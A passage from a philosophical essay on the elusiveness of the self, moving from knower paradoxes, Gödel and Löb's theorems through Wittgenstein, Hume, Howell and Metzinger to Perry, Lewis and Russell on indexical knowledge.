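- Closure: if Ada knows φ, and ψ follows from φ by arithmetic, then Ada knows ψ.

The contradiction then takes five steps:

1. S ↔ ¬K(⌜S⌝), by the diagonal lemma.
2. S follows from K(⌜S⌝) → S. If Ada knew S, then S would be true, and by line 1 she would not know it. So she does not know S, and by line 1 again, S is true.
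3. Ada knows that K(⌜S⌝) → S, by known factivity.
4. So Ada knows S, by closure and line 2.
5. By factivity S is true, so by line 1 Ada does not know S, which contradicts line 4.

Anyone else can reason through line 2 and conclude without a problem that Ada does not know S. A problem arises when Ada draws the same conclusion.

In 1963, Montague proved a variant that replaces known factivity and closure with a single rule, necessitation. Under this rule, a theory that proves φ also proves K(⌜φ⌝). A theory with factivity proves S, as in line 2. By necessitation it also proves that Ada knows S, which S denies. So no consistent theory that includes arithmetic can have a predicate with both factivity and necessitation. The rule is powerful because it applies to everything the theory proves, including factivity. *A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics* points out that a truth predicate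 would satisfy both conditions, so Tarski's theorem about truth is a special case. *The surprise examination or unexpected hanging paradox* also treats the knower as a theorem and concludes that no such knowledge predicate is possible.

Belief leads to similar trouble. According to *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012), "mere *belief* in soundness is already deadly". If we read K as "Ada believes", lines 1 to 4 still hold as long as Ada believes that her beliefs are true, because those lines do not use factivity. She therefore ends up believing S. If she also believes that she believes S, then by line 1 she believes the opposite of S, and her beliefs are inconsistent.

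### Ways out

We have to reject at least one of the principles. Dropping factivity would turn knowledge into belief. Closure is false of real people, who overlook many consequences of what they know. But Ada has to follow only one short deduction, and it is hard to see why she couldn't.

The remaining option is to weaken known factivity. *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023) shows that this can avoid the contradiction while keeping factivity itself. The obvious objection is that truth is part of what "knowledge" means, so anyone who understands the word should know that whatever she knows is true. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* answers with Gödel's distinction between objective and subjective knowledge. Mathematicians might come to know through an empirical argument that mathematics is sound, in which case its soundness would not be a mathematical result. The restriction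 can also be small, because the derivation above uses known factivity only for the sentence S and does not involve Ada's knowledge of chemistry.

Another approach is to split knowledge into levels, as Tarski did with truth. Knowledge at level 0 covers only sentences that do not mention knowledge, knowledge at level 1 may also cover sentences about knowledge at level 0, and so on. The sentence "Ada does not know this sentence at level 1" mentions knowledge at level 1, so only knowledge at level 2 or above can cover it. Ada can then know at level 2 that she does not know it at level 1. But no sentence can be about all of her knowledge at once, not even "everything I know is true".

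*A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes* (2023) avoids this drawback. It keeps a single knowledge predicate that applies to every sentence and adds a truth predicate to express the principle that knowledge requires truth. Because of Tarski's theorem, such a theory can't treat "S is true" and S as equivalent for every S, so the restriction applies to truth instead of knowledge.

Thomas Bolander's thesis *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection* (2003) deals with computer systems that reason about their own beliefs. Bolander draws graphs that show which sentences depend on which others, and uses them to prove that several theories of such systems are consistent.

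Philosophers and computer scientists who use epistemic logic usually treat knowledge as an operator instead. An operator attaches directly to a sentence, as "not" does, and needs no code number. All the principles above are then consistent together. Deleting every K shows this, because factivity becomes "if φ, then φ" and the other principles become equally harmless. The diagonal lemma gives no S here, because it works with predicates of numbers. But an operator cannot express "Ada knows something that Bob doesn't" unless the language is extended, because it has no variable for what she knows.

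This escape also fails if the knower knows too much about its own construction. William Reinhardt proved that no knowing machine can know both that everything it knows is true and which program generates its knowledge, and *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2011) gives a short proof. Let e be the code of a program that lists exactly the sentences the machine knows, and let R be an arithmetical sentence equivalent to "program e never lists R". If the machine knew R, then R would be true, so program e would never list R, and the machine would not know it. So the machine does not know R, program e never lists R, and R is true. A machine that knows both facts about itself can follow this argument and so know R, but then program e lists R, which is a contradiction.

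R is about a program and a number and does not contain K, so the diagonal lemma applies to it even when K is an operator. The machine can know either of the two facts without the other, so self-description and self-trust are each possible, but they cannot both be complete. Storing the text e is not enough to produce the contradiction, which arises only if the machine also knows that e generates everything it knows.

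### A theory that derives its own limit

Formal systems of arithmetic face the same choice, and they keep the self-description. Let T be such a system, write □φ for the arithmetical sentence that T proves φ, and let Con be ¬□(0 = 1), which expresses that T is consistent. In a standard system, □ has these features:

- (a) If T proves φ, then T proves □φ, because it can check the proof.
- (b) T proves that if □(φ → ψ) and □φ, then □ψ.
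- (c) T proves □φ → □□φ, so it can carry out the reasoning behind (a) itself.

These resemble necessitation and closure. By Montague's theorem, a consistent T cannot also prove every instance of □φ → φ, even though all of them are true if T is sound.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that T cannot prove Con, if T is consistent. The formalised version is more surprising, because T proves the theorem about itself:

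1. T proves G ↔ ¬□G for some sentence G, by the diagonal lemma.
2. T proves □G → □□G, by (c).
3. T proves □G → □¬□G, by line 1 with (a) and (b).
4. So T proves that if G had a proof, a contradiction would have one too. In other words, T proves Con → ¬□G, and therefore, by line 1, Con → G.
5. By (a) and (b), T proves □Con → □G.
6. From lines 4 and 5, T proves Con → ¬□Con.

The last line means "if this system is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency". T cannot prove the second clause on its own. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so if T proved that there is a statement it cannot prove, it would also prove its own consistency.

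Martin Löb showed in 1955 that the system T can prove □φ → φ exactly when it can prove φ. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add ¬φ to T as an axiom. The enlarged system proves ¬□φ, the statement that T does not prove φ. This is equivalent to the statement that the enlarged system is consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so the enlarged system is inconsistent, and T proves φ. Arithmetic can therefore prove "if arithmetic proves that 2 + 2 = 4, then 2 + 2 = 4", but only because it proves that 2 + 2 = 4.

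Yanofsky presents Löb's paradox, which seems to prove any sentence A. The argument uses a sentence C equivalent to "if C, then A". If C is true, then "if C, then A" is also true, so A is true. This proves "if C, then A", which is equivalent to C, so C is true and A follows. Yanofsky suspects that the diagonal lemma is missing a restriction, but Tarski's theorem already supplies one. To construct C, we need a formula that means "if the sentence with number x is true, then A", and arithmetic has no such formula. It does have a formula that means "if the sentence with number x is provable, then A", which leads to Löb's theorem without a paradox.

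A system can sometimes prove that a sentence is provable with a much shorter proof than the sentence itself requires. Yanofsky describes sentences, due to the logician Rohit Parikh, that amount to "this sentence has no proof shorter than n symbols". In a consistent system, such a sentence has no proof that short. But if it had no proof at all, it would be true, and one could prove it by checking every string shorter than n symbols. So it has a proof, and this argument is a short proof that it does. If n is a trillion, the system can prove on a single page that the sentence is provable, although any proof of the sentence itself takes at least a trillion symbols.

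Adding Con as an axiom doesn't remove the incompleteness. The enlarged system proves that T is consistent, but it can't prove its own consistency, which is a different sentence. Two systems can't establish each other's reliability either. Suppose T proves every instance of "if U proves φ, then φ", and U proves every instance of "if T proves φ, then φ". T can verify that U proves each of the instances about T, so T proves those instances too. By Löb's theorem, T then proves every sentence.

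The limit also applies to proving other systems consistent. Ordinary arithmetic can't prove that the much stronger standard theory of sets is consistent, because it could then prove its own consistency. T can't prove the consistency of any system at least as strong as T, including T itself.

### What escapes Ada

The knower sentence S comes closer to the elusiveness thesis than this. Bob can know S but Ada can't, while Ada can know "Bob does not know this sentence", which Bob can't. Each is unable to know a sentence about themselves that the other can know, so the limit is specific to one's own case, as Howell's "particularly" requires. The missing rows in the tables were not specific in this way.

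But Ada lacks knowledge of one sentence. She can still know about herself, since she can know many other sentences that, like S, mention her by name. She may even know that if she reasons consistently, there must be a sentence like S that she can't know.

The paradox also doesn't depend on Ada thinking of herself as "I". Suppose Ada has lost her memory and reads about a scholar called Ada without realising she is that scholar. Like everyone else, she knows that if Ada knows S, then S is true. She works through line 2 and concludes that Ada does not know S. By closure she now knows S, so Ada knows S, which contradicts her conclusion even though she believes she has been reasoning about a stranger. The elusiveness thesis is about what a person finds from her own point of view, but the derivation doesn't require her to take that point of view.

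## Why a point of view does not show the one who has it

If Ada looks inward for herself, she will find thoughts and feelings but no Ada. Several philosophers explain this without the knower paradox or any other diagonal argument. They start from what it is to see from a point of view, or from what thoughts and sensations are like. Most of them conclude that the self has to be missing, though they mean quite different things by "has to".

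### The shape of the visual field

Voltolini reconstructs the reasoning behind Wittgenstein's remark that nobody really sees the eye. If a person could see her eye, either inside her visual field or at its origin, the field would have roughly the egg shape of Wittgenstein's drawing. It does not have that shape, so she cannot see her eye in either place. If the metaphysical subject stands to the world as the eye stands to the visual field, the subject is neither a part of the world nor its origin.

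The egg-shaped drawing of the visual field is misleading because it has an outline. Someone who slowly brings a pencil forward from behind her ear will eventually see it, but she never sees a dark strip that it comes out of. She learns how far her sight reaches without seeing an edge. In the *Philosophical Remarks*, Wittgenstein points out that "boundary" means different things in "the boundary of the visual field" and "the boundary between red and blue", which has a colour on each side. He also objects to the blurred margins of Mach's drawing. A person can look straight at a blur on paper, but never at the margin of her own sight.

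On Voltolini's interpretation, the field has an orientation. Some things in it are above or to the left of others, but it does not contain one eye that is mine and others that are not. He calls this structure perspectival and treats it as necessary. An orientation is not an object that could appear in the field.

The first premise of the argument is plausible only if seeing the eye "in relation to the field" means seeing the field spread out from it, as in the drawing, because a woman who sees her eye in a mirror does not find an outline round her visual field. A camera beside her could show her a view like the drawing on a screen, with her head on the left and the things she is looking at on the right. But she would see that picture within her own visual field, which would still have no outline. The argument therefore rules out only her seeing her visual field as a thing with an eye at one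 end. She can still see her eye, and even a picture of herself looking.

Voltolini adds that Wittgenstein later made this necessity depend on contingent facts. According to the *Remarks*, people think of space as going on behind them because they can turn round and look. Without the feeling of being able to turn, they would have a different idea of space. An animal with eyes all round its head might have no use for the word "behind". The structure of a visual field may therefore vary between animals, but no eye will ever lie in any direction from itself.

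### The eye and the limit

The *Tractatus* also describes the subject as a limit of the world. The philosopher David Weiner thinks this is a better comparison than the eye, because it captures a logical necessity, whereas the eye wrongly suggests an empirical one. Both comparisons come from Schopenhauer, and Weiner takes him to be the "you" whom Wittgenstein corrects in 5.633. The "you" may also be Wittgenstein's younger self, who wrote in June 1916 that he stood in the world like his eye in its visual field.

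A limit can be necessarily absent from what it limits without any self-representation, as the viewpoint is in the geometry of sight. For example, 1 is the limit of the numbers less than 1 and is not among them, but it is among the numbers less than 2. The word "logical" here therefore does not by itself support the logical reading.

Weiner and Voltolini disagree mainly about how good the comparison with the eye is. Weiner means an organ, which a mirror can show, while Voltolini means a geometrical property of the field. Neither uses a limit on what the subject can represent to derive the subject's absence.

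### The geometrical eye

Wittgenstein returned to the eye in the *Blue Book*, which he dictated to students in Cambridge in 1933 and 1934. He considers someone who feels like saying that whenever anything is seen, "it is always I who see", and who points to his eyes as he says "I". Wittgenstein accuses him of a mistake like confusing the "physical eye" with the "geometrical eye".

Nakagawa (2021), in *「幾何学的な眼」と感覚与件*, argues that the text of the *Blue Book* contradicts a common interpretation of the geometrical eye. Many interpreters take this eye to be the point from which the visual field opens out, which would make the *Blue Book* repeat the *Tractatus* in better terminology. Nakagawa attributes this interpretation to Jaakko Hintikka, David Pears and Hitoshi Nagai. A man who tries to point to his eye can check his success by feeling his arm rise, feeling his finger touch the eye, seeing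 his hand come towards him, or watching in a mirror as the finger approaches the eye. Wittgenstein uses "geometrical eye" for what the man points to when the mirror is the only test, so the geometrical eye is one that the man *sees*. Nagai noticed the mismatch and concluded that Wittgenstein had confused his two kinds of eye, whereas Nakagawa concludes that the interpreters had. Nakagawa also notes that Wittgenstein writes "eye (or eyes)", and the plural hardly fits a metaphysical subject.

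The tests can disagree. Nakagawa imagines a mirror on the man's right, in which his finger seems to point straight at his eye. A view from above would show the finger out to one side of his head, but the mirror hides this sideways distance because it shows him in profile. He is pointing at his geometrical eye by the mirror test, but at air by the other tests. Nobody would conclude that he has discovered a second kind of eye beside his head. Nakagawa argues that philosophers draw that sort of conclusion about "I" when they restrict the tests for using the word and then believe they have found a special object that it names.

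Nakagawa concedes that Wittgenstein used "geometrical eye" for the self in some lecture notes and spoke of an "eye of the visual field" in lectures that G. E. Moore wrote down, so the interpreters have some basis in Wittgenstein's other texts. But if Nakagawa is right about the *Blue Book*, there is an alternative to both the logical and the perspectival reading, which is that the search may fail because the searcher has ruled out everything that could count as finding herself.

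Wittgenstein describes a man who says "it is always I who see" but admits that by "I" he does not mean his body, his behaviour or even his memories. All that remains of his claim is that whenever anything is seen, something is seen. Wittgenstein compares him to someone who builds a clock and fastens the dial to the hand, so that the two go round together. The hand always points to the same number, so nobody can tell the time from it.

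This is a good diagnosis of the man's sentence, but it does not fully explain what happens when people look inward. A woman who ignores her body and her memories for a moment can still notice an ache or boredom. We still need to explain why she notices these but does not find the one who is bored.

### What Hume and Sartre looked for

Howell separates two arguments in Hume. The first starts from Hume's claim that every genuine idea derives from an impression, meaning a sensation or feeling. The idea of a lasting self would need an impression that stayed the same throughout life, and none does. The second is Hume's report that he looked inward and found only perceptions. Someone who rejects Hume's theory of ideas can dismiss the first argument on that ground, but not the second.

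Sartre thinks that when we look for a self we do find something like one, but it isn't what is doing the looking. A man absorbed in repairing a radio thinks about wires, and no self appears to him. If he stops to reflect, his thoughts and feelings gather into something he calls "I". But this "I" is the object of his reflection, not the self, if there is one, that is reflecting. In Sartre's words, the consciousness that says "I think" is "precisely not the consciousness which thinks".

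Howell says that this would look contrived without some deeper reason to think that a subject cannot be an object. A minute later, the man can reflect on his earlier reflection. Sartre's point then amounts to a delay, much like the one between Rickles's acts of knowing, each of which can be known in a later act.

In *Self-Knowledge and Self-Identity*, the American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker claimed to have a conclusive argument, independent of experience, against "self-acquaintance", a perception of the "I" that would entitle a person to make first-person statements. Such an argument might go as follows. Suppose Hume had perceived something inside himself and noticed that it was cold. To conclude "I am cold", he would have to know that the thing was *him*. If he recognised it by a faint glow, he would already have to know that he was the one who glowed, and looking at the thing again would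 not tell him that. Some of his knowledge of himself must therefore come from something other than perceiving a self.

This argument does not use a diagonal, and it seems to hold for any subject. It limits what Hume could learn from perceiving himself, but leaves open whether he could also do so, just as a man who already knows who he is can still see himself in a shop window. Shoemaker adds that the argument works equally well against the bundle theory, on which the self is just a collection of perceptions. Hume's failure to find a self is therefore no reason to prefer that theory.

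### Shoemaker's dilemma

In a later essay, *Introspection and the Self*, Shoemaker questioned whether the self is especially elusive at all. Howell builds a dilemma from the essay. It assumes that selves exist and that thoughts and sensations are properties of selves, as colour and shape are properties of a table. Hume would have denied both assumptions, but most philosophers find them plausible, and the elusiveness thesis is more interesting if it survives them. The dilemma then goes as follows:

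1. The self is particularly elusive only if, on some reasonable notion of perception, people perceive tables and pains but not selves.
2. On a narrow notion, perceiving a thing means having a sense impression of it, which helps to identify it and may misrepresent it.
3. On this notion nobody perceives a self by introspection. But nobody perceives a pain either, because people do not have sense impressions of their pains. They just have the pains.
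4. On a broad notion, perceiving a thing means perceiving one of its properties.
5. On this notion people perceive tables by perceiving their colour, and they perceive themselves by perceiving their own sensations.
6. So the self is no more elusive than a pain on the narrow notion, and it is not elusive on the broad one.

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm used the broad notion to answer Hume. If heat and cold, love and hatred are ways in which a person is affected, then Hume found himself every time he stumbled on one of them. Shoemaker compares experiences to the bending of a branch. Perceiving experiences but never the one having them would be as odd as perceiving bendings but never branches.

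Hume could not reply that a table is different. He argued that no sense could reveal a substance, because a substance is not a colour, a sound or a taste, and the same argument applies to a table.

Both Hume's report and the dilemma treat sensations as things that a person perceives. *An Essay on Self-Awareness* (2003) denies this, arguing that a perceiver does not perceive her own mental representations but perceives other things, such as a table, *by means of* them. Porto (2023) traces a related idea through Wittgenstein's work: the rejection of an inner picture or screen that the mind's eye looks at. If there is no such screen, it is less surprising that nobody finds a viewer in front of it. But people do notice their headaches, whatever that relation should be called, so we can still compare headaches with selves without using the word "perceive".

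Step 3 is open to a more specific objection. *Introspection and perception* (1988) argues that people often identify their mental states, and sometimes misidentify them, much as they do physical objects. Someone may mistake her hunger for anxiety, for example, but she does not make the same kind of mistake about *whose* state it is. In an example from the *Blue Book*, a man may see a broken arm beside him after an accident and think it is his when it is his neighbour's. But if he has a toothache, it makes no sense to ask whether he is sure that he is the one who has it.

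So even by the narrow standard, there is a difference between a person's states and the person. The elusiveness thesis needs this sort of difference, but the difference does not settle the matter. Being unable to mistake oneself for someone else might mean that the self is hidden or that it is too obvious to miss. *Introspection and perception* suggests that the self plays the role in talk about mental states that external reality plays in talk about physical objects. The self would then be the background against which people identify their states, rather than another item to identify.

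### Howell's way between the two notions

Howell thinks both notions of perception are wrong. The narrow one leads to a regress if it is supposed to cover all awareness, since being aware of a sense impression would require a further sense impression, and so on.

The broad notion fails for ordinary objects, because perceiving one of a thing's properties is not enough for perceiving the thing. At dawn, a person can see from the brightening sky that the sun is rising before she sees the sun. She can also hear a cat's miaow without perceiving the cat, and if the cat is hiding, she still has not found it.

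An obvious repair is to count only intrinsic properties, which a thing has independently of its relations to other things. The brightness of the sky is not an intrinsic property of the sun. But a person's thoughts and sensations are intrinsic properties of her, at least on the usual view, so with this repair she would perceive herself after all.

Howell answers with the example of a record. Being a recording of Brahms's second piano concerto is not an intrinsic property of the record, and someone listening to the music can forget that there is a record. Its roundness is intrinsic, and she can hardly see the roundness without seeing the record. But the mere fact that roundness is intrinsic could not have this effect, because that is a fact about the record and not about the listener's mind. What matters, according to Howell, is that people usually perceive intrinsic properties *as belonging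 to* their owners. He defines the feature like this:

A property F presents an object x to a subject S if and only if S cannot perceive F without perceiving it as a proper part of x.

On his account, a person perceives a thing if and only if she perceives a property of it that presents it to her. The question is then whether thoughts and sensations present the person who has them.

Howell argues that mental states do not show the person who has them, because they are intentional, meaning directed at something. A sensation of red makes a person aware of the apple's surface. To find out whether it is raining, she looks out of the window instead of searching among her beliefs, and to judge whether a painting is beautiful, she studies the painting. Philosophers call such states transparent. While a state is transparent, the person is aware of the world through it, and it does not strike her as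 a property of herself. Music can similarly make a listener forget the record, although the mental state, unlike the record, is intrinsic to the person.

Howell allows that transparency has exceptions. A person can step back from a belief, or study a sensation for its own sake. A short-sighted woman who takes off her glasses does not think the street itself has become blurry, and she may attend to the blur. But the blur then becomes an object she is examining and no longer seems to be a modification of her. Her mental states therefore fail to present her both when they are transparent and she looks past them, and when she inspects them.

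The table's brownness, squareness and hardness appear together in one place, as features of a single thing that a person can point at and say "that is in my way". When she introspects, she can pick out an itch or a worry, but not their owner, whom she can only describe as "the one who has these".

### The pain in the foot and the pain that is mine

Howell accepts that every pain comes with the knowledge that it is mine, but denies that this knowledge is a perception of myself, though it seems like one. A woman in pain knows the fact that she is in pain, but she is not an object of her own awareness in the way that the record is when she sees its shape. Philosophers call this kind of self-awareness propositional rather than objectual.

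His definition does not obviously support this answer. It requires only that if she perceives the pain, she perceives it as part of her, and someone could say that to feel a pain *as mine* is to perceive it as part of me. Howell would have to reply that "as mine" adds a fact about the pain without showing its owner. That distinction is reasonable, but the answer then depends more on it than on the definition. A follower of Chisholm who rejects the distinction will conclude that the self is present in every feeling, and the two sides may then disagree about little except the word "perceive".

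Bodily sensations cause another difficulty, because a pain in the foot does present the foot. Howell notes that people can in a sense introspect their fingers, since aches and itches seem to be located there, but he finds nothing similar for "the self proper". Whether he is right depends on what the self is. If it is the whole living human being, then the foot is part of it, and someone with a sore foot perceives at least part of herself from the inside. If it is the brain, as Howell thinks likely, it is hidden from this kind of awareness because brain tissue has no pain receptors. This is why surgeons can operate on the brain while the patient is awake.

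The surgeon can see the brain, and so can the patient if someone holds up a mirror. But on Howell's account, the patient cannot perceive the brain by having the thoughts and sensations that are its properties.

### A constant hum

Hume wanted an impression that was always there. Howell imagines that Hume gets one, such as a low hum that accompanies all his thinking or a red spot that is always in view. Howell thinks that this would not satisfy Hume and should not. Hume could attend to the hum, but nothing about it would make him think it was himself.

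Making the hum more informative does not help much. Suppose it rises in pitch when Hume is angry and stops when he is asleep. He could then use it to gauge his moods, as he might use a pulse meter. A surgeon might even trace the hum to a part of Hume's brain, and if Howell is right about selves, Hume would have been hearing himself all along. But he would have learned this from the surgeon. He could not tell from the hum alone that *he* was the angry one, for the same reason that he could not tell this from a glow.

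The example is the best evidence that Hume's failure was more than bad luck, because in it he gets what he asked for and is no better off. But it also suggests that he asked for the wrong thing. If nothing he could find would count as success, then he loses nothing by not finding it. Howell says that any candidate would lack the subjectivity of a self, because it would appear to Hume as an object. Here Howell's account comes close to Wittgenstein's fixed dial, although Howell still believes that there is a self to perceive.

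### How strong the necessity is

Howell says that it is essential to mental states that they do not present their bearers. If they did, he argues, they would show us ourselves instead of the world and could not serve their purpose.

The word "instead" is doubtful. Someone who presses her finger on a table feels both the hardness of the table and the pressure in her fingertip. A photograph can show a wedding and also carry the serial number of the camera that took it. A state could likewise be directed at the world and also carry some sign of whose state it is. Directedness rules out states that show only their bearer, but Howell needs it to rule out states that show their bearer at all.

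To exclude the serial number as well, he has to rely on the hum. The person would see the number as an object, like anything else in the picture. This may be right, but it is a claim about what could count as perceiving oneself *as a subject*, and it no longer follows from the purpose of mental states.

Directedness may not be needed for elusiveness either. Some moods do not seem to be about anything. A woman may wake up gloomy without being gloomy about her job, the weather or anything else. If such moods exist, Howell's account implies that the self should appear in them, unless something else prevents it. Yet the self seems as absent from a vague gloom as from seeing an apple. Howell could answer that the gloom must have a very general object, such as life as a whole, or that the woman has already begun to inspect her gloom. If neither answer works, transparency explains the self's absence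 in many cases but not all.

The necessity in Howell's account is conditional. If a being has states that direct it to the world, and if perceiving itself would require those states to show it as the one who has them, then it will not perceive itself. The first condition is a fact about what minds do. We can suppose without contradiction that a creature feels only warmth and is never aware of anything outside itself. Howell would say that such a creature is not properly a subject. That makes the condition part of what "subject" means, but it still concerns awareness of a world, not how completely the creature can represent itself.

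### A self-model that the system recognises as a model

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger goes further than Howell in *Being No One* (2003), arguing that nobody has ever had or been a self. Instead, the brain constructs and updates a self-model, which seems to be a self because the brain cannot recognise it as a model.

Metzinger also uses the word "transparent", but for a representation that the system using it cannot recognise as a representation. Transparency in Howell's sense explains why a self does not appear, while transparency in Metzinger's sense explains why a self seems to appear. The two explanations are compatible. Someone in front of a perfect panorama painting seems to see a valley and does not notice the canvas, and both effects have the same cause. Similarly, a person may seem to meet herself, with her cold hands and her bad mood, without noticing whatever produces the model.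 Metzinger concludes that there is no self, and Howell concludes that the self is probably the brain that has the model, but they may differ mainly about what to call a self.

Metzinger's idea suggests a test that Howell's does not. The test is to imagine a woman who is always aware that her experience of herself is a model. When she reaches for a cup, she feels her arm and is also aware, without working it out, that this feeling is her brain's estimate of where the arm is.

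She seems conceivable, and ordinary life offers partial examples. A lucid dreamer still sees the street but knows that she is dreaming it. A patient with a phantom limb, a weaker example, knows that the arm is gone but still feels it. Marking a model as a model does not start a regress. The mark is itself a representation and needs marking too, but it can cover itself, as in "all of this is an estimate, including this note". The architect's drawing referred to itself in the same way, with its remark about the copy in the hall. So nothing in the structure of self-representation forces a system to mistake its self-model for a self. If human beings do make this mistake, it is because of how their brains work.

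The woman would no longer have the impression that Metzinger wants to explain. She would also have less trouble than Hume did, because she would experience every feeling as the product of a particular brain. By Howell's definition, her feelings would then present that brain to her, and if the brain is the self, she would perceive herself from the first-person perspective. Howell could object that the mark is only another hum, something that appears to her as an object. But then his thesis would depend entirely on the words "as a subject", since she would learn from the mark, without inference, what her feelings belong to.

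The act by which she notices the mark might still elude her. To examine it more closely, she has to turn her attention to it, and that may take a further act. Sartre would say that she can never observe an act while she is performing it. Even if he is right, she can examine each act a moment later, and a friend with a good enough scanner could watch it while it happens.

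## What a complete impersonal description leaves out

Suppose the friend with the scanner also records everybody else's brain, along with the furniture, the weather and the position of every atom, and prints the whole record without using "I", "you", "here" or "now". The woman can read all about herself in it, including what happens in her brain when she looks inward. But she can't learn from it which of the people in the record she is.

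Usually she could work it out. She sees that she is wearing a green coat, finds that only one person in the record is wearing one, and concludes that she is that person. But "I am wearing a green coat" was not in the record; she learned it by looking down.

### The shopper and the two gods

The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail got thicker with every lap, until he realised that the torn sack was in his own trolley. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) points out that he had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He stopped following the trail because he came to believe something he would have expressed as "I am making a mess".

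If we replace "I" with "Perry", the explanation no longer works. The belief "Perry is making a mess" explains why he stopped only if he also believed "I am Perry", which contains "I" again. Seeing himself would not have been enough either. Perry imagines seeing the messy shopper in mirrors at the ends of the aisle without recognising himself. He could point and truly say "he is making a mess", but he would only walk faster rather than stop.

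Perry calls beliefs about who one is, where one is and what time it is "locating beliefs". Two lost campers can believe every sentence in the same guidebook and still disagree about which lake is in front of them.

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, goes further and imagines two gods who know exactly what their world is like. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both know that their world contains two such gods, but neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis suggests that looking at what they throw might not help, because they may see every part of their world equally well and so be unable to tell where they are seeing it from.

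### Centred worlds

Philosophers often represent what somebody knows as the set of possible worlds, or complete ways things might be, that her knowledge has not ruled out. Let w be the gods' world. Each god has ruled out every world except w, so {w} represents his knowledge, but he still has something to learn.

Lewis therefore uses centred worlds, which are pairs consisting of a world and one of its inhabitants. If t is the god on the tallest mountain and c the god on the coldest, each god's knowledge is

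{(w, t), (w, c)}.

When t finds out who he is, he rules out the second pair and is left with {(w, t)}. Lewis describes this as self-ascribing the property of living on the tallest mountain. Ordinary knowledge fits the same scheme, since someone who learns that glue dissolves in acetone self-ascribes the property of living in a world where it does.

Lewis found the device of centring a world on an individual in W. V. Quine's work. Quine had considered applying it to a cat that is running from a dog and wants to be on a roof. A world may contain one such cat on a roof and another in a dog's jaws, so the world as a whole is neither what the cat wants nor what it fears. The cat wants the world centred on the cat on the roof and fears the same world centred on the cat in the dog's jaws.

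The difference matters for decisions too. Perry describes an amnesiac, Rudolf Lingens, who is lost in the library at Stanford and reads his own biography there without recognising himself. Lewis adds a second amnesiac, lost in the Widener Library at Harvard. The way out is down at Stanford and up at Widener, so if both men go down, only Lingens gets out. Both outcomes occur in the same world, about 3,000 miles apart, so even if Lingens knew that this world was the actual one, he wouldn't know whether going down would get him out.

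Lewis argues that the god on the tallest mountain could know that w is the actual world and still not know which of its two mountains he lives on. This answers the objection that the gods are ignorant about worlds after all. According to that objection, there may be another world v, exactly like w except that the gods have traded places, and the god doesn't know which of the two worlds is actual.

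### A map without a dot

Lewis compares the gods' knowledge to a map without a dot marking its own location. Leaving out the dot doesn't misrepresent the country, as leaving out the railways would, and it has the advantage of making the map portable. He sees no "unbridgeable gap" between impersonal knowledge and other knowledge.

In *The Situated Self*, the philosopher Jenann Ismael applies the comparison to science. She describes the world of physics as a fixed arrangement of events, like places on a map, and asks where on it we can find the creatures who drew it. One of her examples is a map on the wall of a shopping mall, with a red dot labelled "you are here". The dot refers to a place partly by being at that place. A photograph of the map still shows the dot, but someone looking at the photograph at home is not at the place it marks. Whoever put up the map had to know where it would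 hang, and the dot stays correct as long as the map stays there.

In *On Saying and Showing*, A. W. Moore makes a similar point about Wittgenstein's visual field. He treats the field as a region of space in front of somebody and imagines a complete description of its contents that never mentions anything outside it. The description can't state that someone sees these contents from a point at the field's edge, but it uses words such as "left" and "right", so its form shows there is a viewpoint. Moore's other example is a language whose only sentences have the form "X is at (i, j)". These sentences can specify what is at any point of a grid but not where the grid is.

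In both examples, a richer language can say what the poorer one only shows. Moore contrasts this with the *Tractatus*, where Wittgenstein claims that some things can't be said in *any* language. The viewpoint is therefore missing from the examples because the poorer language lacks the words for it, and adding a few words would supply it.

Thomas Nagel thought that a complete impersonal description leaves out something deeper. Nagel (1983), in *The Objective Self*, asks how it can be a fact about a world with no centre that one of its inhabitants, Thomas Nagel, is *me*. The usual answer is semantic. "I" refers to whoever is speaking, so Nagel says something true when he says "I am Thomas Nagel", and nothing more needs explaining. Nagel was not satisfied with this, and Stalnaker (2007), in *On Thomas Nagel's Objective Self*, agrees that more needs to be said about where a point of view belongs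 in an objective world. Ismael's *Précis of The Situated Self* opens by quoting the mathematician Hermann Weyl, who was similarly puzzled. Weyl was "a real individual man" who rode the subway, but he also seemed to himself to be a "vision" open to reason.

Nagel proposed that everyone has an "objective self", which views the world from no particular position and is surprised to be looking out through one person. This describes the surprise well but doesn't answer the question. If both gods have objective selves, the complete description includes both, and neither god can tell from it which one is his.

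### Russell's barrier theorem

The example of the gods only suggests that something doesn't follow from an impersonal description. The logician Gillian Russell proved it, first in *Indexicals, context-sensitivity and the failure of implication* (2011) and later, in a form that covers several such results at once, in *How to Prove Hume's Law*. The later version is short enough to give here.

A model specifies which individuals, places, times and worlds there are and what is true of them. It also contains a context, made up of a speaker, a place, a time and a world, where the speaker must be at the place. Two models are *context-shifts* of each other if they differ at most in who is speaking and where. A sentence is *indexical* if it is true in some model and false in a context-shift of that model. Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every model in which the premises are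 true.

The theorem is that non-indexical premises do not entail an indexical conclusion, unless the conclusion is true in every context-shift of every model of the premises. The proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose the exception does not apply. Then some model M in which the premises are true has a context-shift N in which the conclusion is false.
2. The premises are non-indexical, so a change of speaker or place can't make them false. They are still true in N.
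3. In N the premises are true and the conclusion is false, so the premises do not entail the conclusion.

Suppose Clara and Dora are exactly alike and sit in rooms that look exactly alike from inside, Clara in room 1 and Dora in room 2. If they swap rooms, every description in general terms stays true, but "Clara is in room 1" becomes false. This swap therefore shows only that a description without names leaves something out. In the proof, both women instead stay in their seats, and Dora replaces Clara as the speaker.

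| Sentence | Clara speaks in room 1 | Dora speaks in room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clara is in room 1, and Dora is in room 2 | true | true |
| Everyone is in a room | true | true |
| I am in a room | true | true |
| If I am Clara, I am in room 1 | true | true |
| I am here now | true | true |
| I am Clara | true | false |
| I am in room 1 | true | false |

The top two sentences are impersonal. Even if we added every other impersonal truth about the two women, they would all be true in both columns, so a reader couldn't use them to work out which column she is in. They therefore don't entail either of the bottom two sentences.

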